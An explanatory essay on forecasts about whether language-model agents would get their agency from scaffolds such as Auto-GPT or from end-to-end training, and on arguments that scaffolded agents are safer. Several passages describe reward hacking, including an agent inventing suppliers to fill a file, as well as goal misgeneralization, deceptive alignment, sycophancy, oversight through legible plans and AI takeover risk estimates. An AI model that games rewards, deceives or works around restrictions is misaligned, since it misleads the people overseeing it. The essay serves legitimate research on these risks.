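# The prediction that language models would become agents through scaffolding rather than training

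## What does it mean to say that a language model's agency comes from its scaffold?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, pursues a goal over many steps by searching the web, running programs or editing files. The agents that drew public attention in the spring of 2023, such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, combined a general-purpose model like OpenAI's GPT-4 with a scaffold, which many writers in 2026 call a "harness". A scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out the actions the model writes down. Many people expected this arrangement to last, with the agency in the scaffold and a passive text predictor inside it. From late 2024, developers instead trained models to act over many steps. Whether the expectation failed depends on what it means for agency to "come from"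 a scaffold, because the phrase covers several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes it as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error on an enormous body of text. A program generates text by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it to the text so far, and repeating the process with the longer text. A model trained only to predict text is a base model. All later training is post-training, which includes instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good answers) and reinforcement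 learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for what it produced. The public version of GPT-4 in 2023 already had post-training, so even the early scaffolds rarely used a base model.

Sampling from a language model only produces text. A base model given the line "Find three suppliers of cardboard boxes and compare their prices" will continue it as a web page might, perhaps with more office chores or a table of three made-up companies. If the text so far looks like the log of a web search, the model will probably write the search results too, because it predicts the result of an action in the same way as it predicts the action. Sampling ends when the model produces an end-of-document token or the text reaches a length limit, and no more computation runs until another program calls the model.

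The same base model can continue a villain's monologue or a customer complaint, which makes it hard to say whose goals its text expresses. According to the simulator framing, which Shanahan and colleagues take from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, the model has no goals of its own and produces text as if written by whatever character or process the prompt implies. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator (the base model plus the sampling procedure) from the characters it generates. A character can appear to have beliefs and plans, but they write that the simulator has "no agency of its own". They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chat model that has supposedly thought of an object will answer each question consistently, but if the player has it regenerate the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies,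 because it never settled on one. Their account is mainly about base models, and how far it applies to models with heavy post-training is a separate question.

### One cycle of Auto-GPT

If a predictor only writes text, something else has to carry out the actions it describes. Suppose a small firm asks Auto-GPT to find three suppliers of cardboard boxes, compare their prices for a thousand boxes and save the comparison in a file. The steps below follow two sources. One is the prompt and sample run that a developer posted in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The other is the code for a version of Auto-GPT's loop in LangChain, a software library for building on language models. Here, to "decide" means only to produce output that determines what happens next.

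1. The code assembles a prompt. The firm's goal sits in a numbered list near the top. Below it come constraints, twenty available commands (a Google search, reading a web page, writing to a file, doing nothing, declaring the task complete), some general advice and a required reply format. There is also a summary of past actions, which on the first turn contains little more than "I was created", as Maarten Grootendorst shows in an illustrated walk-through. The user has decided the goal and Auto-GPT's programmers have decided everything else. The model has decided nothing yet.

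2. The code sends the prompt to the model, which replies in JSON, a rigid notation that a program can take apart. The reply has fields for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command. For the boxes, the plan might be to search for suppliers, open three of their sites, note the prices and write the file, and the command would be a web search. The model decides both the plan and the command.

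3. The code extracts the command's name and arguments and ignores the plan. If the name is not on the list, the code returns an error message and the model tries again. So the code decides whether a reply counts as an action. Lilian Weng (2023), in an overview of such agents, observed that much of the code in the demonstrations of the time did nothing except parse model output, because models made formatting errors.

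4. A person may step in. According to Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, the program pauses after each loop for the user's input, which then enters later prompts. In "continuous mode" it carries on without one.

5. The code runs the search and collects the result. What the result contains is up to the search engine, so for the first time in the cycle the text includes something that the model did not predict.

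6. The code joins the model's reply to the search result and stores them as one entry. On later turns it retrieves old entries that bear on the current text and puts them back into the prompt. Here the code decides what the model will see again, although the model can also save notes to a file, and the prompt urges it to.

7. The code builds a new prompt and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing from the previous call. It receives the goal, its own earlier plan and the list of search results as so much text, and it chooses the next command, say opening the first supplier's page. The cycle repeats until the model issues the command that declares the task complete. LangChain's version counts the loops but never acts on the count, so apart from a user who types "stop", only the model's own declaration brings the run to a normal end.

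Auto-GPT's to-do list is therefore a passage in the model's reply, and the model can rewrite it or drop it at any turn. BabyAGI, a smaller program by Yohei Nakajima, keeps the list in the code. In the version in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, one model call carries out the first task on the list, another proposes new tasks based on the result, and a third puts the list in order. Unlike Auto-GPT's code, BabyAGI's code guarantees that all three steps happen in every round, but the model still writes every task. The simplest form of BabyAGI also has no tools. LangChain describes it as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks", and on the box assignment it would compare suppliers without looking any of them up.

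The code makes so few of the decisions that a person can take over its part. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* describes how a developer spent a night running the loop through GPT-4 by hand. The developer found that Auto-GPT kept starting helper agents (further calls to a model, each with its own small assignment) to make choices that the main model could have made in its own reply. Removing those calls from a rewritten version roughly halved the number of model calls and, in the developer's judgement, improved the results. This is one person's experience with toy tasks such as writing a story about flowers, so it carries little weight as a measurement, but it does show that much of what looked like machinery in the scaffold was the model prompting itself.

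*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, expresses the same division of labour in symbols. It defines an agent as a pair $(m, h)$ of a model $m$ and a scaffold $h$. The scaffold consists of three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$, which run the model on a task $x$. At turn $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, which holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. $C_h$ uses this state to select the context that the model receives, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$. The model then draws an action from its distribution over possible replies, $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. $U_h$ carries out the action and produces an observation $o_t$ and the state for the following turn, $(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t, x)$. The cycle repeats until $T_h$ stops it. The model appears in only one of the three expressions, but that count is a poor measure of how much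 it contributes. In LangChain's Auto-GPT, for example, $T_h$ only checks whether the model has named the finishing command, so the model judges when the job is done even though the stopping rule is part of the scaffold.

From late 2024, developers began training the model itself on whole tasks, using reinforcement learning that rewards success, and then running it in a simple loop that passes its commands to tools and returns the results. The model learns in training to plan, check its work and change course, whereas Auto-GPT needed a prompt instructing the model to do these things.

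### Acting at all, acting well, and acting towards what

In the textbook sense, which Shanahan and colleagues give in a footnote, an agent is any software that takes in observations from an environment and acts on that environment in a closed loop. The program in a thermostat meets this definition. Shanahan and colleagues reserve "full agency" for something that acts for itself, and they deny it to chat models. The dispute about scaffolds concerns a sense between these two. It is close to the one in Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), an early essay on Auto-GPT that loosely defines agency as flexibly pursuing goals. A system has agency in this sense if it pursues a goal, possibly one given to it entirely by someone else, over many steps and chooses its actions based on their results, without a person deciding each step. Auto-GPT qualifies in continuous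 mode, and arguably even when a user approves every command, since the user doesn't choose the commands.

Asking where a language model's agency comes from may mean asking what lets the system act at all, what makes it act well, or what determines its aims. We can answer each question by changing one part of the system and leaving the others alone.

Without the loop, GPT-4 returns a single reply to the firm's request. That reply may be an excellent plan for comparing box suppliers, but no comparison is made. The claim that agency comes from the scaffold is therefore true as an account of what lets the system act at all. It is trivially true, though, because it also holds for every later agent. However a developer trains a model, its output is still text until some program executes it. A scaffold is also not sufficient for agency. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023)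 tested several models in the same Auto-GPT scaffold on the first 50 instructions from WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products copied from Amazon. A purchase counted as a success only if the product, its attributes, its options and its price all matched the instruction. Vicuna, an openly available model, scored zero because it could not produce replies in the required format, which left the scaffold with nothing to execute.

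The other models in the experiment could all act, but some did so better than others. GPT-4 succeeded on 24% of the instructions, Anthropic's Claude on 14% and GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, on 12%. Those percentages represent only twelve, seven and six purchases, and each model was run once, so the shopping result alone is weak evidence of a difference. The gap was much wider on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, where GPT-4 succeeded on 48.5% and the other two on about 8% each. Every model used the same scaffold, so the difference has to come from the models.

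Changes to the scaffold also moved the scores. Yang and colleagues got poor results when the prompt described the tools without examples, and much better ones after they added one to three examples. When GPT-4 also received suggestions from a small model trained on shopping demonstrations, its success rate in the store rose from 24% to 30%, or to 32% with five suggestions at a time. Competence therefore has more than one source, and it is useful to ask how much each part adds. Some of that competence would be hard to write into a scaffold. For example, one box supplier may quote a price per hundred and another per thousand, or a quote may leave out delivery. Auto-GPT has no code to handle this, so the comparison will be wrong unless the model accounts for the difference.

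The firm typed the aims, and the code copied them into every prompt. If the firm replaced the sentence about boxes with one about office chairs, the same model in the same loop would look for chairs. So the obvious source of the aims is the written instruction, which is part of the scaffold only if one counts the prompt as scaffold, as people in 2023 generally did. Auto-GPT's programmers had also added standing instructions to work without the user's help, avoid legal complications and finish in as few steps as possible. But the written goal leaves a lot open. If the search turned up only two suppliers that sell in the right quantity, the system could report the shortfall, relax the requirement or make up a third company. Its choice would depend largely on dispositions that the model acquired in training. Training could even override the instruction. Weng noted in 2023 that models occasionally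 refused to follow instructions in the prompt.

A model trained on whole tasks, given the firm's same sentence about boxes in a bare loop, still needs the loop in order to act, but more of its skill probably comes from training. If the training tasks rewarded any file that listed three suppliers, even invented ones, the model may have learned just to fill the file, and nobody would find that out by reading the prompt.

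## Who expected scaffolds to supply the agency, and who expected training to?

The view that training would produce agents is older than Auto-GPT. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to people who hoped that developers would build only "tools", meaning systems that give advice and leave humans to act on it. Branwen argued that tools would lose out to systems trained by reinforcement learning to act, because a tool has to wait for a person at every step, which is slow and expensive. The essay also argues that learning to act makes a system better at thinking, because gathering data, running an experiment and deciding how long to work on a problem are all actions that a system can learn to choose well. The essay came out two years before the first GPT model and is not about text prediction.

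Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described such training more concretely in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. In her scenario, a company trains one large network, called Alex, to do research at a computer as a remote employee would. Alex learns to predict data, then to imitate people at work, and then practises a wide range of tasks by reinforcement learning, with scores from human raters and automatic tests, and nobody writes a planning routine for it. Cotra assumed for the sake of argument that this recipe would scale to very capable systems, but did not claim that it was the only one that could.

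GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made it look possible to build agents more cheaply. If a prompt and a loop were enough to make it plan and act, nobody would have to pay to train a model through practice, as Alex was trained.

### Forecasts from the spring of Auto-GPT

Seth Herd wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* in April 2023, soon after Auto-GPT appeared. He thought it "very likely" that such programs would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM". Herd considered dividing up hard problems and checking progress central to human intelligence, and he thought a scaffold could add the parts of this that GPT-4 lacked: executive function (keeping to a goal and choosing what to do next), reflection on its own earlier thoughts, and memory of the task so far. He was also struck that BabyAGI took only about three days to make, with GPT-4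 writing all the code, and he inferred that improvements might come easily too. He expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a year.

Herd hedged his forecast, calling the existing programs limited and error-prone and saying that he was predicting progress in the near future. He also expected every improvement to the language model, and to the program around it, to make agents smarter. He therefore treated the scaffold as amplifying whatever the model could already do. In the forecast, he said almost nothing about training the model itself to act over many steps, though he later concluded that step-by-step reasoning had needed more specialized training than he expected.

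In the same month, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was harsher about the programs but nearly as hopeful about their successors. He wrote that Auto-GPT had accomplished nothing, then softened this slightly because some users found it handy for market research. It strayed from its task, got stuck in loops and left jobs half done. But hardly anyone had yet tried the obvious fixes. He expected better memory, focus, prompts and monitoring even without any other advance in AI, and he thought it reasonable to expect "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as the parts improved.

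Auto-GPT keeps dividing a task until each piece is small enough for the model to do directly. Mowshowitz argued that once a system can reliably complete pieces of a certain size, it can treat each one as a single step in a larger task, then repeat the process at the next size up. This argument depends heavily on reliability. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds independently 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 36% of the time. Mowshowitz did not claim to know how far the process would go, but he expected the tinkering to show which problems were hard for the underlying model and which needed only the right scaffold.

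Mowshowitz went further in a reply to the writer Sarah Constantin. She had argued that Auto-GPT fell far short of a dangerous agent, which would need a causal model of the world and a goal that stayed the same even when the agent changed how it described the world. She expected neither in the 2020s. Mowshowitz thought that, after years of tinkering by people across the internet, the code wrapped around a model could probably keep a goal steady about as well as humans do. He thought causal understanding would come as models got better at modelling the world. He therefore expected ordinary software to supply the persistence that people often regard as the core of agency.

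AI researcher Beren Millidge compared a scaffolded language model to a computer in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, published on 12 April 2023. In his analogy, the model is the processor, the prompt is its working memory, and an external store of text is the disk. The scaffold is the program, and each call to the model is one operation that takes in text and returns text. Early computers became useful as people wrote larger programs for faster processors, and the analogy suggests that language models will develop the same way. Taken literally, it puts the plan in the program, because a processor does not acquire a plan by getting faster. Auto-GPT fits the analogy poorly because its language model also writes the next instruction.

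Hopes for scaffolding continued after the first programs. In March 2024 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and of the online-course company Coursera, wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that "agentic workflows" would drive a great deal of AI progress that year, perhaps more than the next generation of models. In these workflows a model might draft, criticize and revise its work, use tools, plan, or divide a job among several model calls, whereas most users asked for an answer in one pass. Ng cited results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved 48% of them in one pass and GPT-4 solved 67%, while GPT-3.5 inside an agent loop solved as much as 95%. On these figures, adding the loop to GPT-3.5 could improve its score more than switching to GPT-4 did. But each HumanEval problem requires only a single short function, and a program can test the answer and let the model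 try again, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that take hours and have no such test.

### Christiano and Habryka

The forecasters who expected scaffolds to supply the agency mostly didn't engage with those who expected training to supply it. An exception is a long exchange from the summer of 2023. On 31 July Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). RLHF rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Christiano's post defended telling the public what language-model agents could do, partly because he considered such agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

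Christiano had in mind agents made of language models that do tasks a person could understand and pass their results to one another in a form a person could also understand. He contrasted these with systems that developers optimize end to end, adjusting the model on the outcome of the whole task. He expected the "bitter lesson" to apply strongly to end-to-end systems. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human insight. Christiano meant only that knowing how to build a good scaffold would hardly help anyone who was training end to end, not that end-to-end training would win.

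Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #23* (2023), recommended the comments in which Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pushed back. Habryka first objected to the definition. He wrote that Auto-GPT "does not actually work", and that splitting a task into pieces people could follow improved current models' performance on almost nothing. He also doubted that chat models were carrying out tasks that people understood, because their training seemed to have given them a complicated mixture of aims, including flattering the user. He expected matters to move further from Christiano's picture. RLHF, he argued, already favoured short replies, which pushed models to plan internally, and developers would probably go on to train agents in complicated, game-like environments explicitly to teach long-term planning. Habryka's best guess was that this was the fastest path to language-model agents, and that the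 results would not be easy to audit or align.

Christiano answered that language models were doing their most useful work through steps a person could follow. In his view, AI systems "learn to imitate human cognitive steps and then compose them into impressive performance". He admitted that more complex agents added only a little so far, but he thought the trend would soon make them important. He offered to bet that the gaps would widen between a model's snap answers, its answers after a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), and its answers with tools. He guessed that end-to-end optimization would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than the difference RLHF had made.

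This guess depended on Christiano's view that models learned to reason in writing almost entirely by copying human chains of thought. Models do much better when they write out their reasoning before answering. He saw no sign that reinforcement learning was teaching them new ways to think. If he was right, reinforcement learning had little to add, because a prompt or scaffold could draw out the useful steps the model had already learned.

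Habryka thought that Christiano was conflating two techniques. One is prompting a model to think more productively. The other, factored cognition, is more ambitious, because a scaffold starts a separate process to solve a sub-problem and passes the answer back up, as Auto-GPT does with its helper agents. Habryka had been looking for an uncontrived task on which factored cognition clearly beat good prompting, and he knew of none. He also didn't see human-like steps in how Codex, OpenAI's programming model, wrote code. It mostly solved problems in one go, faster than he could have typed the solution. He predicted that as models improved, more of the work would happen inside the network, so their written chains of thought would be a less faithful guide to how they reached their answers. He also expected end-to-end training to make the code that agents write for sub-problems less readable. He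 was "not super confident" that there would be more of this training, but he guessed that there would be, and that it would make a big difference to performance.

Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample. Voyager is a scaffold that lets a language model play the video game Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code. It did much better than Auto-GPT, and its developers had removed the scaffold's parts one at a time and shown that they mattered. The commenter accepted that an agent trained end to end could be better still, but argued that such training is expensive and that for many tasks somebody would "hack together some scaffold monstrosity" that did the job passably before anyone paid for it. Habryka called Voyager a good example, but suspected that scaffolds looked important partly because the people building them could not train the models. He said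 that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would "probably just reinforcement learn a bunch" and perhaps add a little scaffolding that mattered much less. Developers adopted roughly this order of work from late 2024.

Christiano then made more specific predictions. He expected the gap between snap answers and slower methods to keep growing. But for questions of any fixed difficulty, he expected chains of thought to become less faithful as models learned to answer at once. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up a problem so that each call sees only its own part would help about as much as chain of thought. He predicted that models trained by end-to-end reinforcement learning would still reason in "superficially human-comprehensible" steps, divide tasks into pieces people could understand, and use tools through interfaces made for humans. By this point he felt the disagreement was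 "a bit semantic".

Part of the disagreement was settled, but the proposed bet would not have settled the rest. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought and use tools will also do much worse when it has to answer at once. The gaps Christiano bet on could therefore widen because of the training he expected to be marginal. Habryka could likewise be right that developers would train agents end to end but wrong that the agents' reasoning would become hard to read.

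Christiano also expected developers to train the model further. In a separate exchange, when a reader asked why he did not stick to chain of thought and decomposition and avoid reinforcement learning, he replied that this probably would not be competitive. He thought the obvious approach was to use those methods to improve performance and then distill the result back into the model, so that it could do the same work in fewer steps. He favoured process-based reinforcement learning for this, in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's judgement of it and never on what happens when the system carries it out. If an agent were comparing suppliers of cardboard boxes, a process-based reward would score its decision to open a supplier's page before anyone knew whether the page listed a price, whereas end-to-end training would score the finished comparison. Although he was the thread's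 main sceptic about end-to-end training, Christiano saw "a good chance" that the process-based version could not compete, in which case developers would need new techniques or would have to carefully bring in outcomes.

Mowshowitz ended up between the two. In April he had expected large gains from scaffolds, and in August he "somewhat" agreed with Christiano that agents built from human-style steps had advantages. But he noted that such agents mostly failed at their tasks, and he expected that as they improved, they would do more of their thinking internally and their strategies would become less human-like and harder to follow.

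### Forecasts with room for both

Cotra's *Scale, schlep, and systems*, from October 2023, attributed recent progress to the growth of the models and to "schlep", the tedious work of turning a model into a usable product. She expected both to continue quickly. Schlep included further training as well as prompts and tools, so her forecast didn't depend on whether scaffolds or training would supply the agency.

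In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness*. He used "unhobbling" to mean any change that lets a model use ability it already has. His examples included RLHF, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and longer context windows. He expected these changes to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague by about 2027. He also suggested that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice its errors and plan over long stretches. In his account, most of the ability comes from pretraining, the initial training on next-word prediction, and scaffolds and further training are both ways to make it usable.

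Some forecasts concerned only how well agents would perform. In August 2023 no agent could complete more than 15% of the tasks in WebArena, a test built around four self-contained websites. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra gave better than even odds that agents would solve over half of the tasks by the end of 2024, and a market on the forecasting site Manifold put the chance at 80%. Such a forecast would be correct whether the improvement came from a better scaffold, a larger model or a model trained to use websites.

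Others doubted that scaffolds would work with ordinary language models. In the comments on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a reader asked what would happen once people spent billions of dollars on proper scaffolds and specialized models. The essayist predicted that this could not work with standard language models, and that any more complex arrangement that did work would no longer count as "just an LLM". Models could by then read 100,000 tokens at a time, but the essayist observed that they still could not stay on target.

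### Four claims inside one prediction

"Agency will come from scaffolds" could summarize several of these forecasts, but it blurs four claims that their authors did not set out separately.

The capability claim is that scaffolds might supply most of the ability to carry out long tasks. Ng came nearest to it when he suggested that workflows might matter more than the next generation of models. Herd and Mowshowitz predicted large gains from scaffolds, which is a weaker claim because a scaffold can double a model's success rate while the model still supplies most of the skill.

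The training claim is that end-to-end training would add little to that ability. Christiano held it, and Branwen and Habryka expected the opposite. This claim is distinct from the capability claim because scaffolds and training are not the only possible sources of improvement. Christiano thought that recent progress in language models had come mainly from greater scale and efficiency, and someone who expected that to continue could accept the training claim while also expecting little from scaffolds.

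The goal claim was that an agent's goals would be the ones written in its instructions, not any learned in training. Herd relied on something like this when he pointed out that the new agents take their goals in English and reason about them much as people do. But he thought it could fail, because an agent might misread its goal or lose it among subgoals, and any continued learning would shift its behaviour over time. Mowshowitz said in April 2023 that he could believe a wide variety of answers about whether training alone might make a model act as if it had goals. Habryka doubted the claim even for the chat models of the day.

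A different objection to the goal claim appears in the comments under *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. A reader suggested that if an agent's reasoning consists entirely of a language model's output, making the model behave is most of what it takes to make the agent behave. The essayist replied by asking the reader to imagine a model trained never to mention murder. A generally intelligent agent built from it would still have to consider deaths, if only to avoid causing them, and would probably find a substitute for the forbidden word. So even if nobody trained the agent as a whole, it could get around a restriction that held for each of its parts.

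The legibility claim is that people would be able to read an agent's plans and reasoning because these pass through text. Herd stated it most confidently, writing that the systems "think in English". Christiano was more guarded. He thought the steps would look comprehensible even after end-to-end training but would explain less and less about the answers to easy questions. Habryka and Mowshowitz both expected legibility to decline.

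Few people held all four claims. Herd's essay comes closest, though it barely discusses the training claim, while Habryka disputed all four in some form. If larger models had made elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, the capability claim would have failed, but an agent could still have taken its goal from the prompt and written its plans in plain English. The goal and legibility claims depend more on the training claim, because training on outcomes can reward aims that nobody wrote down, as with the invented box suppliers, and reasoning that nobody can follow.

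## Why were scaffolded agents expected to be safer?

If an agent pursues only the goals in its instructions and plans in text, people can read its plans before it acts and stop it if they object. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini developed this argument in detail in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They concluded that the rise of such agents should cut estimates of the risk that humanity permanently loses control to AI by a factor of about ten. Paul Christiano reached a similar view that summer for different reasons. Both arguments assume that the language model inside the agent has no aims that conflict with the written goals, and they matter in practice only if developers keep building agents this way.

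### Beliefs and desires in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "language agent" to mean a language model combined with one or more files of sentences, which serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The agent's code determines the role of each sentence. A sentence serves as a desire, for example, if the code includes it in every prompt for a plan. The argument doesn't require the agent to really want or believe anything, only to behave as if it did. Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and Voyager count as language agents, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a set of simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023.

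The characters live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each starts with a written backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. The program records what the character observes in a growing list, uses GPT-3.5 to score the entries for importance, and selects those relevant to the current situation. It also uses the model to draw general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, which it adds to the list. Each day the model drafts a plan from this stored text, and it can revise the plan as things happen. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him, for reasons that anyone could have read in the stored text.

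The argument also requires that a language agent could be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mean an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They point out that many people consider language models a promising path to AGI, and that a scaffold only adds to what a model can do. A language agent would still need suitable tools, enough memory for long plans and a model that reasons well enough to revise them, but they see no obstacle in principle to any of these. This shows that an AGI could have a file of goals and plans attached to it, but not that the file would still control what the system does once the model had become that capable.

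### Three problems with trained agents

Reward misspecification occurs when the score used to train a system fails to capture what people want from it. In 2017 Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red brick over, an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way nobody intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid this problem because nobody has to turn the goal into a formula. A person can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

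Even when the score is right for the training tasks, a system may learn a different goal that earns the same score, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world that had many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. Another of their agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem, though its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that one can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters, and that an agent that knows keys are for opening chests will collect only as many as it needs.

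The remaining problem is uninterpretability. People cannot understand how a system produces its outputs, so they have trouble predicting them. For example, a single neuron in a network may store information about both dogs and cars. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the network inside a language agent is still as hard to understand. But they compare the agent to a person, whose behaviour we explain by beliefs and desires even though their neurons are just as hard to read. A language agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in a file that people can read, and people can also ask the model to list the pros and cons of a plan.

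This is a good case against agents that learn a task from nothing by trial and error, since they start with no information about what a key is for. It is less convincing as a reason to trust language models, which are also shaped by training. Two of the paper's examples of these failures are language models. Models trained with human feedback tend to repeat users' likely opinions back to them. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, also explained how to steal without getting caught. A language agent inherits any such behavior its model has learned, and writing the goal in English doesn't remove it.

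### Where the factor of ten comes from

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their starting estimate from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of propositions. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI arrives and that the propositions in the rows above are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents reduce some of these probabilities "very substantially" and one of them "moderately". They try two readings of those words, a modest one with cuts of 50% and 25%, and a strong one with cuts of 90% and 50%.

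| Proposition | Carlsmith | Modest reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI that won't seek power is much harder than building equally capable AGI that might | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems encounter inputs that cause them to seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
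| All four together | about 10% | about 1.9% | about 0.05% |

The bottom row is the product of the others. Carlsmith's figures give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.099. The modest reading divides this by a little more than five, and the strong reading divides it by 200. The gap is wide because the strong reading cuts two of the factors tenfold, which divides the product by 100, and halves the 65%, which divides it by two again.

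The tenfold reduction in the paper's headline lies between these two readings, closer to the modest one. Cutting the 65% by a quarter and each 40% by about 63% would produce it. The authors say they find it difficult to give precise probabilities, so the factor of ten is best read as a rough judgement that the examples illustrate.

The reasons for the separate cuts also overlap, because both depend on the sentences in the file determining what the agent does. Safe systems become easier to build because people can state goals in English and add constraints such as "do not harm humans". Power-seeking becomes less likely to get out of hand because people, or weaker AI systems, can read the agent's plans and disable it. If the sentences don't control the agent's behavior, both reasons fail, and the risk rises most of the way back to 10%.

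### Christiano's reasons

In the July 2023 post that led to his exchange with Habryka, Christiano thought that worries about an AI takeover came mainly from scaling up black-box optimization, in which developers adjust a network based on its results without knowing how it gets them. An agent like Auto-GPT instead takes steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, because the model predicts what people would do at each step. Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. His argument doesn't depend on the agent keeping its beliefs in a file.

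Such an agent also doesn't need a measurable goal. A firm that wants cardboard boxes can ask for "a good supplier", whereas training an agent on the task requires a score, which the agent may learn to game. Christiano therefore thought these agents might become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao wrote that most known cases had been discovered after the fact in frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. How much this counts against Christiano depends on how developers had trained those systems, since he was writing about agents that nobody had optimized end to end.

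Christiano also expected a good scaffold to let developers use a weaker model. He thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so temporarily serves some other aim. He tied that risk to the complexity of whatever developers optimize end to end, so he expected it to shrink if people designed more of the system by hand. This safety argument depends on his claim about capability, because if scaffolds add little, developers will need a stronger model to get the same ability.

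Dividing a task into parts that people understand also gives them more places to step in. In the search for boxes, a person could check the list of suppliers before the agent opens any of their sites, or have a separate model recalculate the prices. Christiano considered chain of thought and decomposition the most plausible way to turn systems weaker than humans into trusted systems that surpass them. One forum reader doubted that this understanding would scale, because if an agent called its model a million times in a complicated network of prompts, a person might follow any one call without understanding what the whole network was doing.

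Christiano's other reason to welcome progress on agents was timing. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small later investment could cause a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, half of that day would be given back later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He valued the later time more because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and governments would have more reason to act. Even so, he called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents and would have hesitated to do it deliberately for the sake of safety.

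### Easier alignment and misuse

The factor of ten covers only accidents in which people lose control of an AI system, not deliberate misuse. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents make it easier to align AI with what its users want, and argues that this is dangerous. If it becomes easier to give an AI system any goal, it becomes easier to give it a destructive one, and more people will try. An organization that wanted a biological weapon but held back for fear of errors might go ahead once it could read the system's "thoughts". Believing that alignment had become easy would be enough to prompt this, even if the belief were false.

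Yum doubts that developers could restrict language agents to responsible users, since hackers steal software and users find ways around a model's refusals. He also expects the agents to do more harm than good, because some harms are irreversible, malicious users face fewer rules than hospitals or schools do, and causing damage is easier than sustaining a benefit. He compares the situation to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make.

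Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that there may be a trade-off but objects to how Yum weighs it, arguing that the right comparison is with a world where AI progresses at its normal rate and nobody adopts an alignment strategy. Surveillance and cancer detection would improve in that world too, so they are weak grounds for judging language agents. Yum's table of good and bad outcomes also omits a catastrophe from misaligned AI, although preventing one is the main reason to build language agents. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, citing a mistranslated name and some oddly merged photos. Kirk-Giannini replies that the worry is about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

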